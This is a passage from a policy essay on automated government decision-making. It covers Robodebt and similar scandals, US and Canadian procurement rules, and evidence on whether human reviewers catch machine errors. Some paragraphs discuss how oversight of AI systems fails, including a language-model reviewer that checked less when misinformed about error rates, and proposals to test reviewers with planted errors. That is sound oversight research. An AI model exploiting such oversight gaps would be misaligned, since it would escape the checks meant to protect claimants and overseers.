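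### Ten years from launch to settlement

| System | Launch to halt | Launch to last ruling or settlement | People affected | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 4 years 4 months | About 10 years | More than 400,000 | A$2.4 billion |
| SyRI | About 6 years | About 6 years | No comparable count | No mass refunds, as SyRI collected no money |
| MiDAS | 1 year 11 months | About 10 years | More than 40,000, by the first estimate | US$20 million in *Bauserman*, plus other refunds |

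Judicial review did not delay the launch of any of these systems. SyRI is the only one that clearly stopped because of a court order. Michigan's automatic findings ended more than eight years before the final settlement, so other pressures or the threat of litigation must have mattered more.

The delay also weakens the deterrent, because officials have less reason to avoid a mistake if they expect their successors to pay for it. The people who chose a system have often left by the time the government pays compensation. Michigan introduced MiDAS under one governor and settled under another, with money that the legislature had set aside. The Australian government that agreed to the second Robodebt settlement had come to power by defeating the one that ran the scheme.

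### What Australia did next

Australia is the best place to look for an effect on later systems, because few governments have paid so much for an automated mistake. Parliament applied some of the lessons in August 2026, when it changed the law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for about 774,000 people. The agency must now tell someone when it believes they owe a debt and explain why, and participants have 28 days to respond, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). It must then explain any decision to recover the money.

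But the same legislation would also widen automation. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which its explanatory memorandum defined to include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. The majority in *Pintarich* had found that there was no decision because an official had not gone through a mental process. Eight years later, the government proposed to treat a computer as if it had gone through one. Australia's approach is unusually permissive, since Germany and South Korea bar full automation of discretionary decisions under their general laws.

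The government described the power more modestly, as a way to handle administrative tasks, such as claims and payments, with appropriate safeguards. It also agreed to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). A week is hardly enough time to stop a system before it starts. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, called it baffling that the bill would allow automation in such a sensitive area with so few safeguards. Santow, a former human rights commissioner, also argued that automated NDIS decisions would be harder to review.

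Money helps to explain the government's choice. The government budgeted for the wider NDIS reforms to reduce spending growth by A$37.8 billion over four years, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). Most of that saving presumably comes from tighter eligibility and lower funding, and the digest does not attribute it to automation. Even so, the saving looks much larger than the entire cost of Robodebt.

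Aged care is stronger evidence that the scandal did not make the government cautious. In November 2025 the government made an automated tool mandatory for deciding how much support older people receive at home. Human assessors collected the information but could not override the result. Some people whose health had deteriorated asked for a reassessment and were classified for less support. The health department received 834 requests for internal review, the ombudsman opened an investigation, and the Senate voted to let assessors override the tool.

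The government then allowed a correction, but only where the result is "clearly incorrect", according to the independent MP Kate Chaney, quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). These pressures produced a change within a year, much faster than the courts did with Robodebt, but they also came after the tool was in use.

The royal commission had recommended a general legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, but had enacted neither by September 2026, when Kate Chaney introduced a bill to establish both. The bill would require human oversight of high-risk decisions and provide a genuine right to review. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own framework, according to an article on Chaney's website (2026).

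Deterrence is hard to measure because a system that an agency decides not to buy on its lawyers' advice never appears in a court record. Australian agencies may have abandoned some projects after Robodebt, but they are not very open even about the systems they use. In January 2026 the information commissioner's office reported that only four of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so. The visible effect of Robodebt is that the government now seeks legal authority and adds procedural safeguards as it continues to automate.

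This response works better in some democracies than in others. Australia has no national bill of rights, so a government that loses because its system lacked a legal basis can usually ask parliament to supply one. The Dutch government already had a law for SyRI, but the court refused to apply that law because it violated a human rights treaty. Judicial review should therefore slow delegation more in countries where courts can overrule legislation, though one Dutch ruling is not enough evidence to estimate by how much.

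### Generative AI in official decisions

Generative AI can write the reasons for a decision as well as help reach it, but so far there have been more warnings about it than court rulings on it. The US government has been experimenting with using AI to write federal regulations. Former officials warned that courts might overturn those regulations, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists. That risk could make agencies check drafts more carefully, but it did not stop the experiments.

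Canada's immigration department refused an applicant, Dr Adé, based on facts that were not in her file, and reopened the case when her lawyer complained. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) discussed her case in an article about AI in immigration processing, although the invented facts do not prove that a machine produced them. A court can set aside a refusal that rests on nonexistent facts without determining whether a person or a machine wrote it.

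Courts may find it harder to deal with a language model that gets the facts right. Safarian won because the officer's stock phrases did not explain the refusal. A model could, in seconds, generate a logical, individual explanation that mentions every document in her file, even if the officer had read none of those documents. A judge who looked only at the evidence and the reasons would have little ground to set that refusal aside.

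## Rules on what governments may buy and deploy

Rules on buying and deploying AI apply while an agency is choosing a tool or preparing to deploy it, whereas courts usually see a system only after it has affected somebody. Before the tool handles a real case, officials must classify it, assess its likely effects, test it, write certain terms into the contract and obtain approval. They must then monitor it in use. A senior official can often waive some of these requirements.

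Requirements that must be met before an agency buys or deploys AI could slow delegation without anyone going to court. However, most of these rules are instructions that a government gives its own agencies, and it can rewrite them without asking the legislature, as the United States did in 2025.

### A loan tool in the American process

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers how they buy it.

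Suppose a federal housing agency wants to buy a machine-learning tool that reads applications for home repair loans and recommends whether to approve them. Its staff first need to know whether the memoranda apply. Software that follows only human-written rules is not AI under M-25-21, so a program that rejects every applicant above an income limit would need no AI impact assessment. M-25-22 also exempts common commercial products with built-in AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. The loan tool learned from past applications, so both memoranda cover it.

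The staff must then decide whether the tool is "high-impact", the category that triggers most of the duties. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, among other things, people's rights, their safety or their access to housing, credit, jobs and important government services. M-25-21 lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as handling loan applications, detecting benefit fraud, screening job applicants and identifying criminal suspects. An official who thinks a listed tool is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, whom every agency must appoint. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a tool out of the category.

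The loan tool is on the list, so the purchase goes roughly like this:

1. Before inviting bids, the agency brings together staff who know about purchasing, IT, law, privacy and other relevant fields. They list the likely risks and make a first judgement on whether the tool is high-impact.
2. The agency tells bidders, where practicable, that the use is high-impact and what documents the winner will have to supply.
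3. It tests the competing tools as far as practicable before choosing one.
4. It signs a contract that secures compliance with M-25-21 and lets it check the tool regularly, using test data that the vendor should not be able to see. The vendor may not train commercial models on the agency's non-public data without its consent.
5. It tests the tool for real-world use and writes an impact assessment covering benefits, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. A colleague who had no part in developing the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
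6. An official authorises the tool to operate, which is mainly a decision about information security.

Once the tool is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it, offer a way to give feedback and provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". Applicants must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The memoranda don't require an official to make the final decision, so the tool could refuse loans on its own as long as rejected applicants could reach a human afterwards. This is close to the new British rules and much looser than Article 22 of the GDPR.

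If the tool does not meet these minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using its AI functions. One way to avoid that is to run the tool as a pilot, which is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. M-25-21 sets no maximum number of months or applicants for a pilot.

The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular tool after finding in writing that the requirement would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. These are real constraints, but chief AI officers also have the job of promoting AI in their agencies, which gives them a reason to find that a safeguard impedes operations too much.

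### What changed from 2024

The 2025 memoranda replaced two that the Biden administration had issued the year before, but kept much of their content. As Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains, the new memoranda merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category. They kept provisions for testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human intervention and waivers.

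The threshold has changed, though, from AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome in the 2024 rules to AI that is a principal basis for it in the present ones. A score can easily influence an official without being the main reason for a decision. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the uses that agencies had previously flagged, 175 kept the stricter label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, agencies gave as their reason that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

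Agencies disagree on what "principal basis" means. Within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the immigration enforcement agency did not count a tool as high-impact unless its output was the principal basis for a decision, while the border agency classified such tools as high-impact even when it was not. A similar question arose in *SCHUFA*, where a score counted as a decision if the bank drew strongly on it, but here the agency using the tool answers the question.

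The 2024 rules also required agencies, where practicable, to let people opt out of an AI-enabled decision in favour of a human. The 2025 version mentions opting out only for pilots. For anyone worried about disempowerment, this was probably a bigger loss than the change of threshold, because an agency that has to offer a human alternative must keep employing people who can decide cases.

M-25-21 appears to remain in force in late 2026, though the evidence is indirect. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), from the federal technology news site FedScoop, describes August advice from the government's personnel office on which hiring tools need the extra safeguards. A DHS directive that took effect in September follows M-25-21 on sharing AI code and requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy.

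### The inventories and the deadline of April 2026

Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The 2025 inventory, which OMB released in 2026, is the latest.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported uses | About 2,100 | More than 3,600 |
| Uses in the strictest category | 351 | 445 |
| Share of all uses | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| Relief from the safeguards | 206 one-year extensions | Very few waivers |

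The figures for uses come from Brookings, and the extensions from BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. Reported uses grew by 69 per cent in a year, so the safeguards evidently did not stop adoption. Some of that growth reflects better reporting. NASA's reported uses alone rose by about 2,260 per cent, to 425, according to FedScoop. Some agencies listed statistical programming languages as AI uses, and the military and intelligence services report nothing. The inventories also count tools rather than decisions, so a tool that refused a million applications would count the same as one that summarised ten documents a week.

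Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact tools or stop using them. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact tools in use and retired another four or moved them back to development. The State Department had retired one tool after a pilot. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the minimum practices.

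The mandate therefore probably led agencies to retire a few tools, although an agency may also retire a tool because it is useless. Other agencies reclassified tools as not high-impact, including two Microsoft office assistants at the Department of Energy and a records management system at the Environmental Protection Agency. Reclassifying a tool is the easiest way to comply, but those decisions may well have been correct, since an office assistant rarely decides anyone's rights.

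Five departments had neither updated their inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions. One was Health and Human Services, which has more active AI uses than any other agency, 447 according to Government Executive (2026). Another was DHS, whose officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by searching a biometric database. The agency that wants to use a non-compliant tool is also the one that must discontinue it, so missing the deadline did not automatically shut down any tools.

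Independent checks have found gaps in the paperwork. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact tools in use lacked some of the required information on safeguards. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counted only 16 tools for which agencies reported an appeal process. An agency that leaves the field blank may still hear appeals, but outsiders cannot tell. Before these memoranda, Congress's audit office, GAO, audited 23 civilian agencies and told 15 of them to correct or complete their inventories.

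Agencies have hardly needed waivers so far. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a document search tool that was not even high-impact. This may change at DHS, where a new directive lets the chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He noted that these waivers have no expiry date and require no notice to Congress or the public. OMB's minimum practices still apply, but agencies enforce those themselves.

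### Canada's human decision-maker and New York's retreat

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, comes much closer to forbidding full delegation. Departments complete a standard questionnaire that assigns each system an impact level from I to IV. At Levels I and II, where the effects are minor or moderate and people can probably reverse them, the system may decide without an official's direct involvement. At Levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard or impossible to undo, a human must make the final decision. A Level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior civil servant, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

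The directive covers software with fixed rules as well as machine learning, so a department cannot avoid it by choosing simpler technology, as an American agency can.

The level depends partly on preparation. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for precautions, such as consulting experts and checking data, gets a 15 per cent reduction in the system's impact score. Level III begins above a score of 50 per cent. A system that scores 55 per cent would therefore drop to about 47 per cent and no longer need a human to make the final decision, though the precautions may well make it safer.

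Canada's directive also leaves some systems out, because it covers only those that make or support a decision about someone. If Chinook only displays data, as the immigration department maintains, the directive does not apply to it.

New York State tried to require human review by statute through the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024. As passed, the act barred state agencies from using or buying automated decision systems without continuing and meaningful human review, if the systems were for public benefits or other functions that materially affect people's rights or welfare. Agencies would have had to assess each system at least every two years and stop using any that produced discriminatory results.

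New York's governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it. In February 2025, within two months of the signing, an amendment replaced most of these provisions with an inventory of state AI systems, a duty to disclose tools used in employment decisions and some protection for public employees' jobs. It removed the general requirement for human review. M-25-21 has lasted longer than that requirement did, although a memorandum is easier to change than a statute.

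### What actually delays a federal purchase

American agencies are slow to buy technology of every kind, so a delay in adopting an AI tool is poor evidence that an oversight rule is working. In the White House (2025) announcement of that year's memoranda, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed slow adoption on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement. He had a political interest in that diagnosis, but Brookings reached a similar one after interviewing current and former technologists from eight agencies. Its list of the main obstacles includes a shortage of skilled staff, aversion to risk, difficulties with procurement and funding, and public distrust, but not the minimum practices for high-impact AI.

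Much of the delay would occur if no human-oversight rule existed:

- The budget process starts a year and a half before the financial year. An agency that wants money for October 2028 has to begin around April 2027, when it can hardly know which models will be on sale.
- Cloud services need a security authorisation through a programme called FedRAMP, and each system needs its own authorisation to operate. Regulators designed both for software that seldom changes, and a major update typically triggers another assessment.
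- Many agencies have outdated computer systems and poorly organised data.
- Hiring is slow, especially for jobs that require a security clearance. From the start of 2025 until Brookings reported in April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

Contract terms that have nothing to do with who decides a case can also cause delay. OMB's December 2025 memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to require suppliers of language models to follow principles meant to prevent ideological bias. The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, then took months and two rounds of public comment to settle its own AI clause, which became mandatory on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions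 clause* that the final version dropped the list of principles but let the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". A trade group warned that parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

Oversight rules create extra work for agencies. When agencies asked for the 206 extensions under the 2024 rules, they cited the difficulty of arranging independent evaluations and completing impact assessments, according to BABL AI. But an extension gave an agency another year to comply while it kept using the tool, so in those cases the extra work did not delay any delegation of decisions to AI.

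The two kinds of delay can also combine, because an oversight rule may lead an agency to run a survey that an older law then delays. M-25-21 requires agencies to collect feedback on high-impact tools from users and the public, where appropriate. Some surveys of the public need approval under the much older Paperwork Reduction Act, and Brookings says the wait is six to nine months.

Staff shortages have a similar effect, because reviewing a system's output takes people. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after workforce cuts, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). An agency with too few reviewers can leave the tool unused, in which case the mandate has slowed delegation, or it can use the tool and let the review become a formality or lapse.

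### Whether clear rules help cautious officials to buy

Clear rules might speed up purchases by protecting the officials who make them. An official who buys an AI tool that wrongly refuses loans may have to explain the mistake to auditors and a congressional committee, but will get little credit for a tool that works. If a memorandum sets out which tests to run and who signs, the official can at least show that everyone followed it. Finland's Immigration Service lacked such protection and could not automate until parliament passed a law.

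The Brookings interviews give some support for this. Technologists who had expanded successful pilots stressed the value of a supervisor's explicit permission to experiment, and directives from both the Biden and Trump White Houses had given them official backing. By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, found that where rules had piled up, agencies and vendors struggled to combine AI guidance with general purchasing regulations. In particular, they struggled to work out when to assess a tool's risks.

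However, the interviews are better evidence for the effect of political backing than for the effect of oversight duties. A directive that only told agencies to adopt AI might have given the technologists as much political cover as one that also required impact assessments. Nobody seems to have compared agencies that have clear safeguards with agencies that have none.

M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses of AI that agencies must presume to be high-impact. In August 2026, the personnel office nevertheless advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category, FedScoop reported. A hiring manager who had hesitated to buy such a tool now has official advice that most of the safeguards probably do not apply.

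## Whether human reviewers change decisions or only approve them

An agency that has to keep humans in the process can usually still choose how many cases they review and how long they spend on each. These choices largely determine how much staff time automation saves, and they also determine whether reviewers can find mistakes.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an official takes H minutes to decide a case unaided. After automation, officials review a share q of the cases and spend r minutes on each review, so the average case takes q × r minutes of human time. Automation can therefore multiply output per official by at most H / (q × r).

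In the earlier example, an office handles 100,000 claims a year at 30 minutes each.

| What officials do | Hours a year | Maximum output per official |
|---|---|---|
| Decide every claim unaided, 30 minutes each | 50,000 | 1 |
| Review every claim, 10 minutes each | 16,667 | 3 times |
| Review every claim, 1 minute each | 1,667 | 30 times |
| Review 5% of claims, 10 minutes each | 833 | 60 times |

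These figures are illustrative, and a real agency would gain somewhat less because officials also answer questions, hear appeals and redo cases. A reviewer who rejects a recommendation needs another 30 minutes to decide the claim afresh, and a colleague could approve 30 claims in that time, so a reviewer with a daily target has a reason to approve when in doubt.

Managers have a similar reason to keep reviews short. Cutting each review from ten minutes to one saves this office 15,000 hours a year, and a mandate with no minimum review time allows it. A reviewer can read the recommendation in one minute but can hardly compare a tenancy agreement with six months of payslips in that time, so the pressure to save time pushes agencies towards nominal review.

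Properly reviewing a 5 per cent sample of claims takes even less time, but the other 95 per cent are then solely automated decisions, which a European authority usually needs a law to make. An agency without such a law can save time only by shortening its reviews. The GDPR may so encourage nominal review, even though this does not meet its requirements.

### What people do with a machine's advice

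Much of the scepticism about oversight laws goes back to the researcher Ben Green, whose 2021 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated systems, 14 relied on officials' discretion to overrule the system, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies call for.

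People are prone to automation bias, and they are also bad at judging which recommendations to reject. London police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition thought the matches were right three times as often as they were. American judges regularly departed from risk scores, but typically to detain defendants whom the tool would have released, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green reports an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their tool's errors.

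Most of the research behind Green's article concerned older automation and simple scores. A later experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, is closer to the situation EU law covers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that tested whether they repaid a loan, then trained AI models to predict the results. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people.

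Some of the professionals decided without AI advice. Others saw advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told them which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. They favoured women when deciding on their own, showed no such preference with the fair model, and discriminated against women with the generic model. The generic model also shifted their choices against Italians.

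Yet these people often went against the model's recommendations. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. An agency that judged oversight by counting overrides would have rated these reviewers highly, even though they still passed on the bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's in-house policy research group, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

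The experiment is limited because the professionals stood to win only a few euros and had no backlog to clear. In an American experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that University of Washington researchers asked people to pick three of five candidates for interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants chose once without advice and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the recommendations, and one countermeasure reduced the bias by only 13 per cent. The 90 per cent in the headline of TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* is far above the 55 per cent in the European experiment.

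The candidates' equal qualifications may explain some of the difference. If two candidates are equally good, nothing in either file shows that the machine is wrong to prefer one of them. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of choices, so even a conscientious reviewer who sees one case at a time may be unable to detect it.

Reviewers can also miss errors that are visible in the individual case. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, though its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

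Evidence on officials who review the output of current models is scarce. Programmers offer a rough comparison, because they now review large amounts of AI-written code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the volume can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. In its survey, developers who used AI to help with reviews had no less difficulty keeping up. Automated tests and user complaints can expose bugs that reviewers miss, but a claimant whom an agency wrongly refuses may not challenge the decision.

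*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that misplaced trust can reduce checking, although its reviewer was a language model rather than a person. The model reviewed drafts by another AI, 30 per cent of which contained a wrong figure. When it had the true error rate, it looked up at least one figure in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the experimenter told it that the error rate was 3 per cent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of cases. The reduced checking saved 21 minutes per draft but lost the client an expected 135 minutes.

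A firm that values its clients would want to restore the checks. A benefits agency has less reason to find out whether its reviewers trust the system too much, because it benefits from the 21 minutes saved while much of the harm from a mistake falls on the claimant.

### What makes review work better

More time would help reviewers if they could use it well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that a language model had graded, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about strategies such as learning where the model was weak and looking for errors there, or concentrating on borderline cases. Similarly, if a benefits office knew that its system handled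 claims from self-employed people badly, it could give reviewers ten minutes for each of those claims and less for the rest.

Faas and colleagues draw on earlier work that sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the result, enough knowledge to recognise a bad one, a fit state to work, and the will to do the job properly. Laws tend to concentrate on the power to change the result, but an officer whose manager treats every override as a delay has little of that power in practice. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre experiment, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

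Some agencies require reviewers to justify each override in writing and get a supervisor's sign-off. This may prevent careless changes, but it also makes approving easier than overriding. Requiring reasons for a random share of approvals would reduce the difference in effort.

Information helps reviewers when it makes the output easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce this overreliance when verifying the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A reviewer can verify "Refused because the March payslip shows €2,900" in a few seconds. Checking a list of 20 weighted factors takes much longer, and the list may look so impressive that reviewers don't try.

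Reviewers are also less likely to over-rely on the machine if they decide before seeing its recommendation. But if they do this for every claim, r is about as large as H and the agency saves almost nothing, so the agency can use this method only for a sample. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends a check of this kind for medicine, in which auditors examine randomly chosen cases without knowing the verdict of the AI that evaluated them. The sample should include cases on which both sides agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

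An agency can also test its reviewers with seeded errors, which are mistakes that it plants deliberately and removes before any letter goes out. Suppose reviewers overturn 100 of the 100,000 recommendations, a rate that by itself shows nothing about how carefully they read. So the agency plants 200 errors:

- If reviewers catch 180 of them, or 90 per cent, the 100 genuine overrides suggest about 111 real errors, of which 11 got through.
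- If they catch 20, or 10 per cent, the same 100 overrides suggest about 1,000 real errors, of which 900 got through.

The calculation assumes that the overrides were correct and that the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that such a test measures only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. It is still far more informative than a training certificate. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes using planted errors to test the people who review the work of AI agents at leading AI companies, and reports that nobody has yet run or published such a test of those reviewers. The EU AI Act does not require agencies to run these tests.

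### How a mandate could speed up delegation

Green argues that an oversight mandate can do harm if reviewers change few decisions, because it legitimises systems that a government would otherwise have refused.

Suppose a city council will not let software decide housing benefit claims alone. The agency promises that an official will approve every decision, and the council agrees. The official then approves whatever the software recommends. If the agency had been unable to make that promise, officials would still be deciding the claims, so the requirement for human review has sped up delegation.

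Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court was worried about accuracy, bias and due process, but it let judges use the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green objects that the score is pointless if it never affects a sentence, and that if it does, it raises all the court's original concerns, which judges' discretion only appeared to resolve.

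He adds that a human reviewer is convenient to blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen the system.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify the system in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the system. This would probably slow delegation much more than requiring a person to sign each decision.

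His argument depends on what would have happened without the mandate, which is hard to observe. If the council in the example would have given in to budget pressure anyway, the reviewer did not speed anything up. The effect is easier to see in the law. Under a rule against solely automated decisions, adding an official can remove the need for statutory authorisation, without the agency having to show that the official makes a difference. The stricter legal test of meaningful involvement and the *SCHUFA* ruling on scores have limited this option in the EU, but someone still has to prove that the review was nominal.

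### Whether a human makes automation more acceptable

Legitimation could also work through public opinion, which researchers have tested more directly. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a 2020 German experiment in which people considered AI in public administration more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and consistently regarded full automation as illegitimate. British surveys have found similar attitudes. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* reports that people are more comfortable with AI when there are safeguards such as human oversight. A recent Ipsos poll, covered in Computing's *Britons fear AI could erode 'human touch' in public services, poll suggests*, found that this fear is widespread.

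So a promise of human review probably wins some support. But Green's argument depends on a stronger claim, that human review makes people accept a system they would otherwise reject as inaccurate or secretive. Horvath, James and colleagues tested almost exactly this claim in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023). In December 2019 they showed 2,143 people in the UK pairs of systems for processing visas or parking permits and asked which they preferred. The systems varied at random in cost, accuracy, appeal rights, openness and the share of the decision that the computer made.

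More human involvement raised acceptance of the visa system and of a parking scheme that left officials little discretion. When officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, people preferred to limit the human share to 25 per cent, perhaps because they didn't trust the council to be fair. Human involvement mattered less than cost and accuracy in every case. Horvath and colleagues found little evidence that it made up for a system's bad features. People disliked an inaccurate system about as much whether officials played a large or small part in the decision. The one clear exception was that people tolerated a higher fee for a parking permit if humans did more of the work.

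The survey suggests that voters are harder to reassure than the Wisconsin Supreme Court was. But it predates ChatGPT, and choosing between two descriptions of a parking scheme is very different from a political fight over welfare.

A newer British survey shows how people react when they learn that review is nominal. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) analysed answers from 1,198 people who each read three scenarios, about taxes, welfare and bail. In some versions, officials did the work. In others, a fast and cheap AI system did it, either with no drawbacks or with one of three problems. In the tax and welfare versions of one problem, the law still required an official to approve every decision, but after staff cuts the officials approved most of them without proper review.

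On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in government averaged 3.21 when officials did the work and 3.71 when people read only about the benefits of AI. It fell to about 2.76 in the group of scenarios that included the nominal review. The feeling of losing control rose from 4.14 with human officials to 5.36 in that group, and it rose a little even when people read only about the benefits.

These results do not isolate the effect of a reviewer, because Wuttke and colleagues never compared the same system with and without one. The scenarios with nominal review also mentioned staff cuts and made it hard to get a human to hear an appeal, either of which could annoy people by itself. The average also includes the bail scenario, which described obstacles to appeal but no nominal review. In the welfare scenario alone, the fall in trust was too small to distinguish from chance, though the loss of control was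 large in all three scenarios.

Nominal review, if it reassures people at all, seems to do so only while they believe the review is real, and they may believe this for a long time. In an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, more than 1,500 workers had either an algorithm or a human as their boss. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), this experience barely changed their views on AI in government, but factual information did change them. Claimants may therefore not turn against a nominally supervised system until a journalist or an auditor publishes how often reviewers override it.

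Together, the surveys only modestly support Green's argument as it applies to public opinion. The argument is more convincing when applied to courts and officials, who can accept the presence of a human as sufficient without asking what the human does.

### What a nominal reviewer still provides

Defenders of oversight can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as aspects of fairness that human oversight can serve, alongside the correction of bias. A claimant can ask a named official what happened, and a court or a parliamentary committee can question that official under oath. Finland delayed new automation for years, largely because under its constitution a person is expected to answer for each decision.

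A hurried reviewer may also notice a breakdown that no single file would reveal. If a system that normally refuses one claim in ten suddenly refuses four in ten, even someone who spends a minute on each claim should see that something is wrong. Officials who only glanced at MiDAS's fraud findings in Michigan would very likely have caught at least some of the false ones. Without a mandate, some organisations would drop even a quick review. The software company StrongDM, for example, instructs its AI agents that humans must not review their code.

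This is a good argument for having somebody in the process, but it has limits. An automatic alarm on the refusal rate would detect the same breakdown more cheaply. Robodebt continued for years after people had questioned its legality, so a person who notices a problem also needs superiors who will act on it. Holding an official accountable is both unfair and ineffective if they had one minute per case and no say in the choice of system.

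Nominal review also preserves little of the government's dependence on its staff, and that dependence is what matters for gradual disempowerment. Before automation, the office in the example needed 50,000 hours of work a year, or about 30 full-time officials. Reviewing every claim for one minute requires about one official. If 30 officials find a new rule cruel, they can resist it together, but the government can easily replace a single reviewer who objects.

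### When the system is better than its reviewers

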